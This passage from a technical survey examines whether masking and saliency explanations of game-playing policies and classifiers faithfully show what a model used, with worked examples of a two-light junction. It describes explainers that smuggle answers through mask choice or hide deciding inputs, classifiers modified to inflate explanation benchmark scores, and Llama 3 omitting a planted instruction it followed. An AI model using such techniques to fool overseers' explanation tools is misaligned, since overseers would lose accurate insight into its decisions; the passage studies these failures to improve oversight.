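A lower score after an edit might only mean that the edit made the game harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose edits meant to make games easier, such as stopping all the traffic on a road that the player has to cross, and tested them on more than 120 people. People did better in 13 of 15 altered games, but even the most adaptable of the deep-learning methods, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. Such a loss shows that the policy depended on something the edit changed, but not whether the policy had used that thing as a cue or was reacting badly to an unfamiliar screen.

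Saliency maps can also pass this kind of test. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of each object in Breakout for policies from four training methods. The bricks received about 60% of the total for DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for A2C and PPO. If the maps were right, recolouring the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN policies much more. Their rewards fell almost to nothing at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO policies played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had not stood out in the maps, had no measurable effect on any of the policies. Beylier and colleagues write that the maps alone could not have established that a policy uses the bricks, but the maps did lead to a correct prediction, which is good evidence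 for using them to form hypotheses.

### Keeping only the claims that pass

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automate the testing with a method called FAX. A language model answers questions about another model, such as why a game-playing policy made a pickaxe. It drafts an answer using standard tools such as SHAP, splits the draft into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each uncertain one. A test of the claim that the policy made the pickaxe to get iron might remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. In the final answer, the language model keeps claims that pass and drops or rewrites those that fail. Claims that remain uncertain can appear only with a warning.

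The tests rely on statements that can be checked by running the policy. For an edited state s′ and a policy π, the statement "the policy chooses action k in s′" is true exactly when π(s′) = k. Kim and colleagues call tools that report such results "inherently faithful", but add that a successful edit does not prove a unique cause or a general rule.

The test of FAX used 41 questions and three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One policy sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided fighting. The language model that wrote FAX's answers also scored every explanation. It used each explanation to predict the policy's action in five edited states, and the score was the share of correct predictions.

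| Source of the explanation | Score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools but no testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The untested answers read just as well as the tested ones but were much worse guides to the policy. Testing specific claims in a draft helped, but asking the language model to reconsider the draft didn't. When Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on identical drafts, testing scored higher on 34 of the 41 questions.

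Even so, more than half of the predictions from FAX's explanations were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may also overstate FAX's advantage, because its explanations can include edits it has already tried, which makes the effects of similar edits easy to predict. They did not compare FAX with a version in which the language model made as many extra queries without aiming them at particular claims. FAX used about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text that the language model reads or writes) per question, compared with 14,900 without testing. No people took part in the evaluation.

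A more basic problem is that FAX can delete a true claim. It may count a claim as refuted when removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged, which is the but-for test again. The sign fails that test at the junction, so FAX could drop the sign from an answer even though the policy read it. Removing the sign and turning the right light red together would reveal the sign's role, but the language model would have to propose that combined edit.

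### Trying every small change

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid relying on anyone to think of the right edit. Their method describes a state as a list of features and measures the distance between two states s and s′ as

d(s, s′) = total difference in the numerical features + number of other features that differ.

The search starts from the state to be explained, moves outwards one unit at a time, and runs the policy in each new state. It continues only through states where the policy makes the same choice. Those states form the "robustness region", and the nearest states where the policy chooses differently are the "minimal counterfactuals". Because the search runs the policy itself and checks every state it can reach, its answer is exact for a deterministic policy.

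At the junction, all four states in which the vehicle goes form one region, and the only minimal counterfactual to the test state is the one where the left light is red. The search runs the policy in all eight states, so it produces a complete record of the policy's choices. That record would be identical for the second program, which reads both lights first.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested policies at three stages of training on a taxi game with 500 states. In one state, where the taxi was at the same place as its passenger, the untrained policy drove into a wall, and its robustness region contained nine states with no obvious connection. The half-trained and fully trained policies both picked up the passenger, and each had a region of three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the choice, as it should. In another state, where the taxi had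 to drive to its passenger, the half-trained policy went the wrong way and had a region of one state, while the fully trained policy went the right way and had a region of 125 states.

A small region can therefore mean precision or confusion, depending on the action. An overseer has to know the task to tell which, so even an exact answer needs some interpretation.

Exactness also limits the method to small problems. FAX could edit 104 features in Crafter. If each had only two possible values, there would be about 2 × 10³¹ states, far too many to search. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops at the nearest counterfactuals. With 104 two-valued features, it would need up to 104 runs to change each feature alone and 5,356 more to change every pair. A mask that marked ten features would reduce this to 55 runs, but the search would miss anything the mask had wrongly hidden.

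All these methods require edits that are meaningful in the policy's environment. Atrey and colleagues needed a rebuilt game, and Blüml and colleagues had to find the right cells in the game's memory. Elashkin and Grumberg leave the choice of features to the user, and warn that explanations in terms of raw pixels may be hard to interpret. Their search also includes states that can't occur in play, since only 404 of the taxi game's 500 states are reachable. To test a vehicle that steers by camera, an overseer would need a simulator that could redraw the road with a different sign or light. Hiding pixels requires no such equipment, which helps explain why masks are so widely used.

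### Explanations that help someone predict

Another version of the view is that the explanation should be tested as a whole. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. They studied language models that explain their own answers, without a separate explainer, but the same test could apply to a mask.

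In their experiment, a language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model, the observer, then predicts its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 0.3, because the observer makes 30% fewer errors. Subtracting the accuracy without the explanation matters because an observer can often guess the answer anyway. The score that Kim and colleagues used does not correct for this.

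Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five models as observers. In most of the data sets, the related questions came from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the problem of impossible edits. Every model's gain was between 11% and 37%. But about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. An overseer who relied on that explanation would have been misled, despite the average gain.

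Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained anything that only the model itself could know by replacing them with explanations from other families' models that had given the same answer. Averaged over model families, the gain was 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and 28% to 33% with the borrowed ones. They interpret the difference, which appeared in every family, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but explanations by models with no access to the process being explained were enough to produce most of the gain.

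Kim and colleagues found something similar when they moved from Crafter to three familiar data sets on diabetes, reoffending and credit. A language model that could not query the classifiers scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70. It could apparently predict much of what the classifiers would do from general knowledge of the subject. When Kim and colleagues retrained each classifier without its most important input, the language model's score fell, while FAX's stayed about the same.

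Testing on a model that departs from common sense, as Kim and colleagues did, can expose explanations that merely repeat common sense, but not a wrong account that predicts every choice correctly. If someone explains the two-light policy by describing the second program instead, an observer who believes the explanation will predict the vehicle's choice correctly in all eight states. This wrong explanation gets a perfect gain of 1 if the observer would have made at least one mistake without it.

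## Whether the mask shows evidence or passes on the answer

A predictor can reproduce the policy's choices from masked inputs without relying on the values they show. The explainer sees the whole input, so it can work out the answer itself. If its masks for "go" differ from its masks for "stop", the predictor can learn to tell the choice from which inputs are visible, whatever their values. Researchers call this encoding, meaning that the choice of which inputs to show carries information about the answer beyond the values shown. An overseer may then mistake inputs that signal the policy's choice for the evidence behind it.

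### Two networks that learn together

L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, looks for the k inputs that are most informative about a model's choice. It aims to maximise the mutual information between the kept values and the choice, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so L2X trains a predictor q together with the explainer and maximises

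average of log q(choice | masked input),

with zeros in place of the hidden inputs. In the derivation, this average is a lower bound on the mutual information, up to a constant.

INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), lets the number of kept inputs vary from case to case and penalizes each one. They train three networks: an explainer, a predictor and a baseline that receives the whole input. The baseline makes training steadier but doesn't change which masks score best.

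In both methods, the predictor receives both the kept values and the positions of the blanks. The explainer selects those positions using the full input, and nothing in the training objective prevents the two networks from using them as a signal.

Masks don't always pass on the answer. Chen and colleagues used L2X to select ten words from each film review, then gave only those words to the original, frozen classifier. It gave the same label as it had for the full review in over 90% of cases. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews. A private code between L2X's two networks would have meant nothing to the classifier or to the people, so the selected words evidently had some content of their own.

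### One pixel per digit

When the mask keeps fewer inputs, it can become purely a code for the answer. Jethani and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the input determines the class, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, then an explainer and predictor trained jointly, with a penalty on the number of inputs kept, will keep at most one input at the optimum. An explainer that keeps at most one of D inputs has D + 1 masks available, including the empty one. It can therefore assign a different mask to each class, and the predictor can learn the assignment and reach perfect accuracy. Keeping more inputs would only increase the penalty.

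An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there are 785 masks that select at most one pixel, more than enough to encode which of the ten digits it is. There are 307,721 masks that select at most two pixels, enough to encode finely graded probabilities for the digits as well. Jethani and colleagues use the same counting argument to extend the result to cases where the input leaves the class uncertain.

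At the junction, an explainer could keep the sign whenever the vehicle goes and keep nothing whenever it stops. A predictor trained with this explainer would match the policy in all eight states while seeing an average of half an input per state. It would need to know only whether the sign was kept, not the sign's value, so the explainer could have kept the right light instead.

Jethani and colleagues found that L2X does almost exactly this. When L2X could keep only one pixel per image, its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, against 97.8% for a classifier that saw every pixel. To test how well the kept pixels alone identify the digit, they used EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained, like REAL-X's, on randomly masked images. Given L2X's single pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits.

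The exact figure may be unreliable, because EVAL-X had to extrapolate to masks unlike any in its training. Training hid each pixel with probability one half, which leaves about 392 visible and almost never just one. But the conclusion about L2X still holds, because no predictor could identify a digit from the value of one background pixel.

### Leaving out the input that decides

The other result from Jethani and colleagues concerns control-flow inputs, like the sign at the junction. Suppose the answer comes from a decision tree that checks some inputs to choose a formula, and each formula uses a different set of inputs. An explainer could keep both the inputs checked on the way and those in the formula, or only those in the formula. The predictor does equally well in both cases, because it can tell which formula applies from *which* inputs it sees. The explainer therefore gets a smaller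 penalty for the number of inputs it keeps if it leaves out the control-flow inputs.

One test of this used artificial data with eleven inputs, where the sign of the last input decides which of two formulas produces the answer. A correct explanation would always include that input. The table shows how often each method included it across three such data sets, as well as the results for digits and a ranking by radiologists. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X whose explainer and predictor learn together, so comparing the two shows how much of REAL-X's advantage comes from training them separately.

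| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | Control-flow input marked | Radiologists' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 25–35% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 38–47% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24–62% | 3.57 |

According to the proof, the jointly trained methods should never mark the control-flow input, but they sometimes did. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a budget large enough to include unnecessary inputs.

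Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a similar problem in 2018 and did not notice any omission, probably because of how they scored it. They reported the median rank of the five inputs that mattered in each case. If four of them rank first to fourth and the control-flow input ranks last, the median rank is still three, the best possible score.

The radiologists ranked masks for 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The jointly trained methods classified at least 73% of X-rays correctly with their own predictors, close to the 78% from full images. Their accuracy fell to between 51.7% and 54.0% when evaluated with EVAL-X, little better than guessing, since about half the patients had the condition. The radiologists judged only plausibility, but their rankings and the EVAL-X results both indicated that these masks left out most of what a diagnosis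 needs.

### What it costs to train the predictor separately

Random masks keep REAL-X's predictor from learning to read the answer from the mask, but they also make its task much harder, because it has to handle every possible subset of inputs. Eleven inputs have 2,048 subsets, few enough for Jethani and colleagues to check EVAL-X by training a separate model on each. EVAL-X scored the explainers slightly lower than those models did, but ranked them almost identically. With 784 pixels there are too many subsets to repeat that check. REAL-X also marked more irrelevant inputs than INVASE did. On one data set, they made up 10.7% of the inputs REAL-X marked, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. In a later study of hospital discharge summaries, REAL-X failed to train at all five settings tried.

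Another, subtler limit of separate training is that the explainer still receives inputs that it doesn't show. Determining whether this matters requires a definition of encoding that doesn't depend on how the networks were trained.

### Encoding as extra information

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply one. Suppose an explainer shows a set of inputs v with values a. The explanation encodes if, for some masks that actually occur,

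p(choice | v has values a, and the explainer chose v) ≠ p(choice | v has values a).

The left side is what someone can infer from the values and the fact that the explainer picked those inputs. The right side is what they can infer from the values alone. Puli and colleagues prove that the two differ exactly when both the shown values don't determine which mask the explainer would choose and knowing that it chose this one changes the probability of the answer. An explainer that picks inputs by tossing a coin meets only the first condition, so it doesn't encode.

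The definition covers codes that look like ordinary evidence. In one of their examples, a reviewer writes that they had a terrible day and that the film was "not great". An explainer might read "not great", conclude that the review is negative, and then show only "terrible", because that word is more strongly associated with negative reviews. The word is in the text and would lead a reader to the right conclusion, but it describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

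Puli and colleagues also ask which scores can detect encoding. A score is a *weak detector* if the explanations with the highest possible score never encode. It is a *strong detector* if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does. ROAR is neither. It removes the marked inputs, retrains a predictor on the rest and gives a higher score when accuracy falls further. If an explainer marks only the light that the vehicle obeys, the other light and the sign carry no information about the choice, so ROAR gives the mask the highest possible score. EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

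Retraining on the *kept* inputs is no safer, because the new predictor can learn the code. Shi and colleagues trained policies from scratch on the pixels their explainers had kept. Those policies could have benefited from such a code, which is another reason to treat their returns with caution.

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × encoding,

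where "encoding" is the mutual information between the choice and the fact that the explainer chose this mask, given the values shown. An explanation that doesn't encode has no penalty, and its EVAL-X score can't fall below that of an empty mask. A STRIPE-X score below that level is therefore a sign of encoding, if the estimates are accurate. The proof of strong detection allows α to depend on the explanations being compared, so no fixed α is certain to catch very slight encoding. Puli and colleagues used 20.

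In one experiment, a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures decided the label "dog" or "cat". Under EVAL-X, showing only the relevant picture scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same picture. Under STRIPE-X, showing only the relevant picture scored −0.87, worse than the −0.61 for always showing the same one. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it always showed the relevant picture and never the colour. In a simulated problem with the same structure, REAL-X left out the control-flow input, the counterpart of the colour, in at least 80% of cases.

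They also asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and mark the words it had relied on, with explicit instructions to include everything it looked at. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives describing the day and the film. In over 70% of cases, the model marked the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 for an empty mask.

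### The junction with fair coins

These scores differ on the two-light policy. Let a, b and c be independent fair coins, so all eight states are equally likely. Suppose an explainer reads the sign and shows only the light the sign names. A predictor trained with this explainer can imitate the policy perfectly by repeating the value it sees, but the masks never show the sign.

Without the code, one green light is weaker evidence that the vehicle should go. The vehicle obeys that light half the time, and otherwise obeys a light that is green half the time, so the chance of "go" is ½ + ½ · ½ = 0.75. EVAL-X therefore gives this explainer log 0.75, or −0.29 in natural logarithms. Always showing the sign gets log 0.5, or −0.69, because the sign carries no information about whether to go, so EVAL-X scores the explainer that hides the sign higher.

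The encoding measure detects information carried by the explainer's selection of a mask, which EVAL-X misses. Given a green left light, the uncertainty about the choice is 0.81 bits. If we also learn that the explainer selected this light to show, we know that the sign reads "left", which settles the choice. If we learn that it didn't, 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the selection of the mask carried 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The table compares several rules for selecting a mask.

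| What the explainer shows | Best accuracy if trained together | EVAL-X score | Encoding (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light the sign names | 100% | −0.29 | 0.31 |
| The sign, always | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| The left light, always | 75% | −0.56 | 0 |
| The sign for "go", nothing for "stop" | 100% | −0.69 | 1 |
| The smallest mask that works on the frozen policy with zero fill | 100% | −0.45 | 0.80 |
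| The sign and the light it names | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Both lights if they match, otherwise the sign and its light | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With α at 20, STRIPE-X puts the explainer that shows only the named light at −4.6, far below all those that don't encode.

The table also explains why REAL-X always marked the control-flow input in one set of experiments and mostly left it out in another. Suppose each kept input adds a penalty of λ. With a perfect predictor, REAL-X's best mask shows two inputs if λ is below 0.29, one light if λ is between 0.29 and 0.41, and nothing if λ is higher. So whether the sign can appear depends on how small the masks have to be. In the test state, where both lights are green, the single light that REAL-X shows could be the right one, since each is equally good evidence of "go".

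The last two rows matter most to an overseer. Both rules have perfect scores and no encoding. But in the test state, one shows the left light and the sign, while the other shows the two lights. The two-light policy read only the left light and the sign. Ruling out encoding guarantees that the visible values justify the answer, but the policy may still have reached it another way.

### Showing only one side

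An explainer can also mislead by hiding evidence against an answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, study this in SHAP, LIME and other methods that explain one chosen class at a time. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the patient's notes include the phrase "denies chest pain". If the highlighting leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

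If a method starts from the *correct* answer when it selects part of the input, the selection can predict that answer better than the whole input does, a problem called label leakage. In tests on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, many of the seven methods of this kind appeared to leak the label. Imperfect evaluators may account for some of the selections' advantage over the whole input, but the advantage was larger than for methods that try to preserve the probabilities of all the classes.

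A trained explainer doesn't receive the correct answer when it is in use, so the parts of the input it shows can't predict that answer better, on average, than the full input can. But it can predict the likely answer and show mostly the evidence for it, which makes the policy look more certain than it was. If the policy gave its choice a probability of only 52%, an overseer deciding whether to intervene needs to know that the decision was close.

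### Filling the gaps with random values

Because the predictor can get information from the blanks, one remedy is to fill them. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) trains the explainer and predictor together but replaces hidden inputs with random draws from the values those inputs normally take. The predictor then can't easily tell which inputs were hidden.

They also prove a more general version of the control-flow result. An input is a *switch* if only the range it falls in matters, such as whether a temperature is above or below 20 degrees. With blanks, the explainer can hide the switch whenever it falls in one particular range, and the predictor can treat a blank as that range. This makes the mask smaller without losing information. The explainer can choose the most common range, so it can hide the switch at least as often as that range occurs.

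For a switch with two equally likely settings, this gives a rate of 50%. The bound implies that such a code exists and does better than the honest solution, but training may not find it, and other codes may hide the switch more often. At the junction, the explainer that shows only the named light hides the sign every time.

On artificial data with a control-flow input, Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE marked that input in about 51% of cases, close to the bound, and L2X in about 58%. REAL-X and Hide&Seek had medians of 100%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of all the inputs that mattered. It would have found over 99% if it had always marked the control-flow input, so encoding the answer in the mask accounts for almost all of its misses. Hide&Seek found 97% to 99%. Hide&Seek ran in 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and about 79 minutes for INVASE.

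Hide&Seek did less well when the inputs, many of them strongly correlated, came from real credit records. On the three problems with a switch, it still found more of the relevant inputs than the other methods did, but 28% to 39% of the inputs it marked were irrelevant. On one problem without a switch, INVASE marked all the relevant inputs and no others, while Hide&Seek found 67% of the relevant ones.

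Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage becomes impossible if the filled-in inputs follow the same distribution as real ones, which requires drawing the hidden values conditional on the kept ones. In practice, they draw each value independently and let the mask blend real and random values, so their method doesn't meet that condition exactly. They still found no sign that the mask leaked information about the switch, even when every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.9.

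But this argument wrongly treats the set of kept inputs as fixed, when the explainer picks the set based on the inputs' values. Suppose an explainer at the junction always hides both lights, and keeps the sign only when its value equals the choice. In half of all cases, the predictor receives the choice in the sign's place. In the other half, it receives a random draw, which matches the choice half the time. By copying the value in the sign's place, the predictor gets the choice right 75% of the time, even though the sign by itself gives no information about the choice and the filled-in inputs are distributed exactly like real ones.

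At this junction, the code isn't worth using, because honest masks achieve a lower loss at any size penalty low enough to make the code worthwhile. The code becomes more effective with more inputs. With twenty-five irrelevant coins, each kept only when it matches the choice, the predictor could recover the choice by majority vote over 99% of the time. Random values make the choice harder to encode and increase the size penalty for doing so. That was enough to prevent encoding in these tests, but it doesn't rule it out.

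Perfect imitation rules out encoding if the random values can take every possible combination. A predictor that is never wrong under those conditions means the kept inputs must be a strict sufficient reason, so their values alone determine the choice.

### Whether freezing the policy is enough

SSINet and similar explainers use the policy itself as the predictor. A frozen policy can't learn a new code, so the one-pixel trick would fail unless the policy already responded to single pixels in the right way. Freezing the policy therefore removes the worst cases that Jethani and colleagues found.

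But the explainer can still learn to produce any small mask that makes the frozen policy repeat its choice. For the two-light policy with zero fill, the smallest masks are empty whenever the vehicle stops and never empty when it goes, so someone who saw only whether the mask was empty could name every choice. The encoding measure is 0.80 bits, more than twice that of the explainer that shows only the named light to a newly trained predictor.

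Puli and colleagues give an example of how an explainer can exploit a fixed predictor. The correct answer depends on whether two coins differ, and two other inputs are pure noise. A badly fitted predictor always outputs "yes" when given only the first noise input and "no" when given only the second. An explainer can therefore get a perfect score by checking the coins and showing the noise input that produces the right answer. The predictor in their example is a faulty EVAL-X, but a frozen policy may respond to masked inputs just as arbitrarily. An explainer can also exploit a policy's sensible responses, as with the word "terrible".

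Freezing the policy therefore limits how much of the answer the explainer can pass on through the mask, but doesn't prevent it entirely. The explainer can only use responses the policy already has, and how much it can pass on depends on the fill value, the size of the mask and the policy. Also using random fill values limits this further, and prevents it if the policy's choice stays the same under every possible filling. The masks are then as large as strict reasons and take as much computation.

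Another approach is to restrict the explainer's access to the inputs. If it chooses each input using only the values it has already shown, its choices carry no information beyond those values. At the junction, it could show the sign first and then the light the sign names. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) reports that all the existing methods it tested leaked, and introduces a step-by-step method called SUWR that is guaranteed not to. The order in which such a method shows inputs can also serve as an explanation, but it may differ from the order in which the policy read them, since the second program at the junction would get the same explanation.

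### Testing a given explainer

An overseer who can run both the policy and the explainer can test for encoding directly. The overseer takes one input and its mask, keeps the visible values fixed, and replaces the hidden values with others that could plausibly have occurred. The overseer then runs the explainer and the policy on each new version, and compares the policy's choices when the explainer returns the same mask with its choices when the mask changes. If the policy chooses "go" more often in one group than in the other, the mask was passing on information that its visible values did not contain.

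Suppose the left light is held at green while the rest varies. With the explainer that shows only the named light, the mask stays the same whenever the sign says "left", and the vehicle always goes. When the sign says "right", the mask changes and the vehicle goes only half the time. With the explainer that also shows the sign, the mask never changes, so there is nothing to compare.

A check that takes less work is to erase the visible values and train a new network to predict the choice from the positions alone. This would expose the one-pixel code for digits. It would miss the explainer that shows only the named light, because the light's position reveals the sign, but the choice can't be predicted from the sign alone.

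The full test is simple at the junction but harder elsewhere. With thousands of pixels, an explainer may never return the same mask twice, so the overseer has to group similar masks or divide the picture into large patches. Puli and colleagues used four patches for their animal pictures and only the five most common selections for Llama 3. The test also needs plausible hidden values. Puli and colleagues suggest using a generative model, but that is another trained network and can be wrong. A clear difference between the two groups, on hidden values that the overseer has reason to believe are realistic, would establish that the explainer encodes. Finding no difference would rule out encoding only for the masks and inputs the overseer tried.

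## Whether behaviour on masked inputs reveals behaviour on real ones

In a masking test, someone blacks out most of a photograph, runs the policy on what is left, and draws a conclusion about the whole photograph. Even if the mask encodes nothing, this conclusion may be wrong, because the policy was trained only on whole photographs. The masked photograph is an out-of-distribution input, and the black area may affect the response as much as the visible part does. Researchers disagree about how much an overseer can learn from that response about the policy's choices on real inputs.

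In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. This cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most photographs, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. When a classifier is this fragile, hiding many pixels can make it fail whichever pixels they are, so a large mask can look comprehensive even if it marks the wrong ones.

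Masking more words can also raise a classifier's confidence after masking the first few has lowered it. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) describe a classifier that rated a film review containing the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with 99.1% confidence. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with a marker for unknown words lowered the confidence to 71.7%. Replacing "The" and "and" as well, leaving only "words", raised it to 94.8%.

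Crothers and colleagues also compared two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that were almost equally accurate at detecting toxic comments. Their score is higher when fewer words have to be hidden, in order of importance, before the classifier changes its answer. BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, because RoBERTa never changed its answer on 86% of the comments, however many words were hidden. That may be sensible, since about 91% of the comments were harmless and hiding words seldom makes a harmless comment toxic. They conclude that such scores can be used to compare explanations of one model, but not to tell which of two models is easier to interpret.

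### Where the response to a blank comes from

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the usual objection to masking is too weak. The objection is that when masking an input changes the output, nobody can tell whether the cause was the missing information or the strangeness of the masked input. According to the paper, a particular trained model has no separate effects to distinguish, only a change in output after some inputs were replaced.

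Their own objection is that explanations made by masking inputs partly reflect chance, when people expect them to reflect what a model learned from data. Suppose a classifier has learned to label single words as positive or negative, and someone measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special mask symbol and recording the change in output. The classifier never saw that symbol in training, so its response to it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Every importance score for this classifier includes that response.

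The same thing could happen at the junction. Suppose the sensors can also send a blank, which never occurs in normal traffic. Two versions of the two-light policy agree in all eight real states, but one treats a blank sign as "left" and the other as "right". Both treat a blank light as red. If masked inputs are replaced with blanks, the smallest mask that preserves "go" in the test state keeps only a for one version and only b for the other. Both versions read the sign and then the left light in that state, so the masks differ only because the versions handle blanks differently.

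### What each fill value assumes

Every fill value rests on an assumption about the policy or about the data.

| Fill value | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or another constant | The policy treats this value as absence | The value may have a meaning, as 0 means "red" or "right" at the junction |
| Blur | The policy needs the detail that blurring destroys | Colour and rough shape survive, so a blurred light may still look green |
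| Marginal draws: values taken at random from other inputs | Hidden inputs vary independently of the kept ones | The result may be a combination that never occurs |
| Conditional draws: values that are likely given the kept ones | The model that supplies the draws is accurate | The draws may put back the evidence that the mask removed |

Even a single method can use different fill values in theory and in practice. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), SHAP is defined using fill values drawn from a conditional distribution, while KernelSHAP, a practical version, draws them from a marginal distribution.

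Marginal and conditional draws can give different results when inputs are correlated. Suppose the two lights at the junction always match, both are green in the test state, and the policy reads only a. Hiding a and drawing it marginally makes it red half the time, and the vehicle then stops. This correctly shows that the policy depends on a, but it relies on mismatched lights, which never occur. A conditional draw always makes a green, because b is green, so hiding a appears to have no effect. Keeping only b would also guarantee "go", although the policy never read it. Conditional draws are more realistic, but they can make an input look used merely because it predicts the one the policy used. Marginal draws therefore seem better here for an overseer who wants to know what the policy used, even though they create unrealistic states.

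Hase and colleagues compared five ways to hide words from classifiers that had not been trained on masked text. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the masked text was closer to the classifier's training data. Using a mask symbol or making the network ignore the hidden positions worked best. Replacing words with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask symbol. Replacing them with words that a language model generated from the surrounding text regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, which is surprising because these replacements look the most natural. Accuracy may be a poor measure of closeness to the training data in this case, because a plausible new word can also give the classifier false evidence.

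### A model that responds differently to masked inputs

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how differently a model can behave on masked and real inputs. A model can easily tell a text with missing words from a whole one, so it can respond to the two in unrelated ways. The researchers modified text classifiers to respond to masked texts in whatever way would raise their benchmark scores, while leaving predictions and explanations on whole texts almost unchanged.

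On film reviews, the classifier's accuracy measure (F1) stayed at 92.4, but comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the marked words are removed, changed.

| How the words were chosen | Original classifier | Modified classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights on the modified classifier scored higher than any real method on the original one. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average, mostly because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the marked words, which left little room for an increase. It rose by 0.20 on a set of yes-or-no questions, where there was more room.

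An ordinary classifier isn't built to inflate its scores, so these figures don't estimate how wrong a typical score is. They do prove that behaviour on real texts places almost no limit on the score. Crothers and colleagues' two classifiers suggest that large differences also arise without tampering. Hsia and colleagues add that their approach might fail if the masked inputs looked like real ones.

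Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on randomly masked inputs, which is supposed to expose explanations that encode the answer. They built each explanation by choosing words from the review that are typical of the label the classifier had predicted, without using anything else about how it reached that prediction. EVAL-X labelled 83.7% of the reviews correctly from ten-word explanations, and matched the classifier's accuracy of 92.5% with longer ones. They counted an explanation as detected only if EVAL-X's accuracy fell more than 10% below the classifier's, so EVAL-X did not detect these.

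This is compatible with the proof by Puli and colleagues that only explanations free of encoding can reach the best possible EVAL-X score. The proof applies to a perfectly trained EVAL-X and exact probabilities, but the real EVAL-X makes mistakes, and accuracy is a coarser measure. In practice, an explanation can score high even if it has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

### Meaningless pixels that are enough

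Some masks leave pixels that look so meaningless that people want to attribute the network's behaviour to the masking itself. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest sets of pixels that keep image classifiers confident when the other pixels are replaced with an average value. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, less than 5% of the pixels was enough on average for 99% confidence. The remaining pixels looked like scattered dots. Four people who saw 5% of the pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for whole photographs.

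Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence in regions where people see nothing meaningful. In larger photographs, the pixels containing this evidence often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

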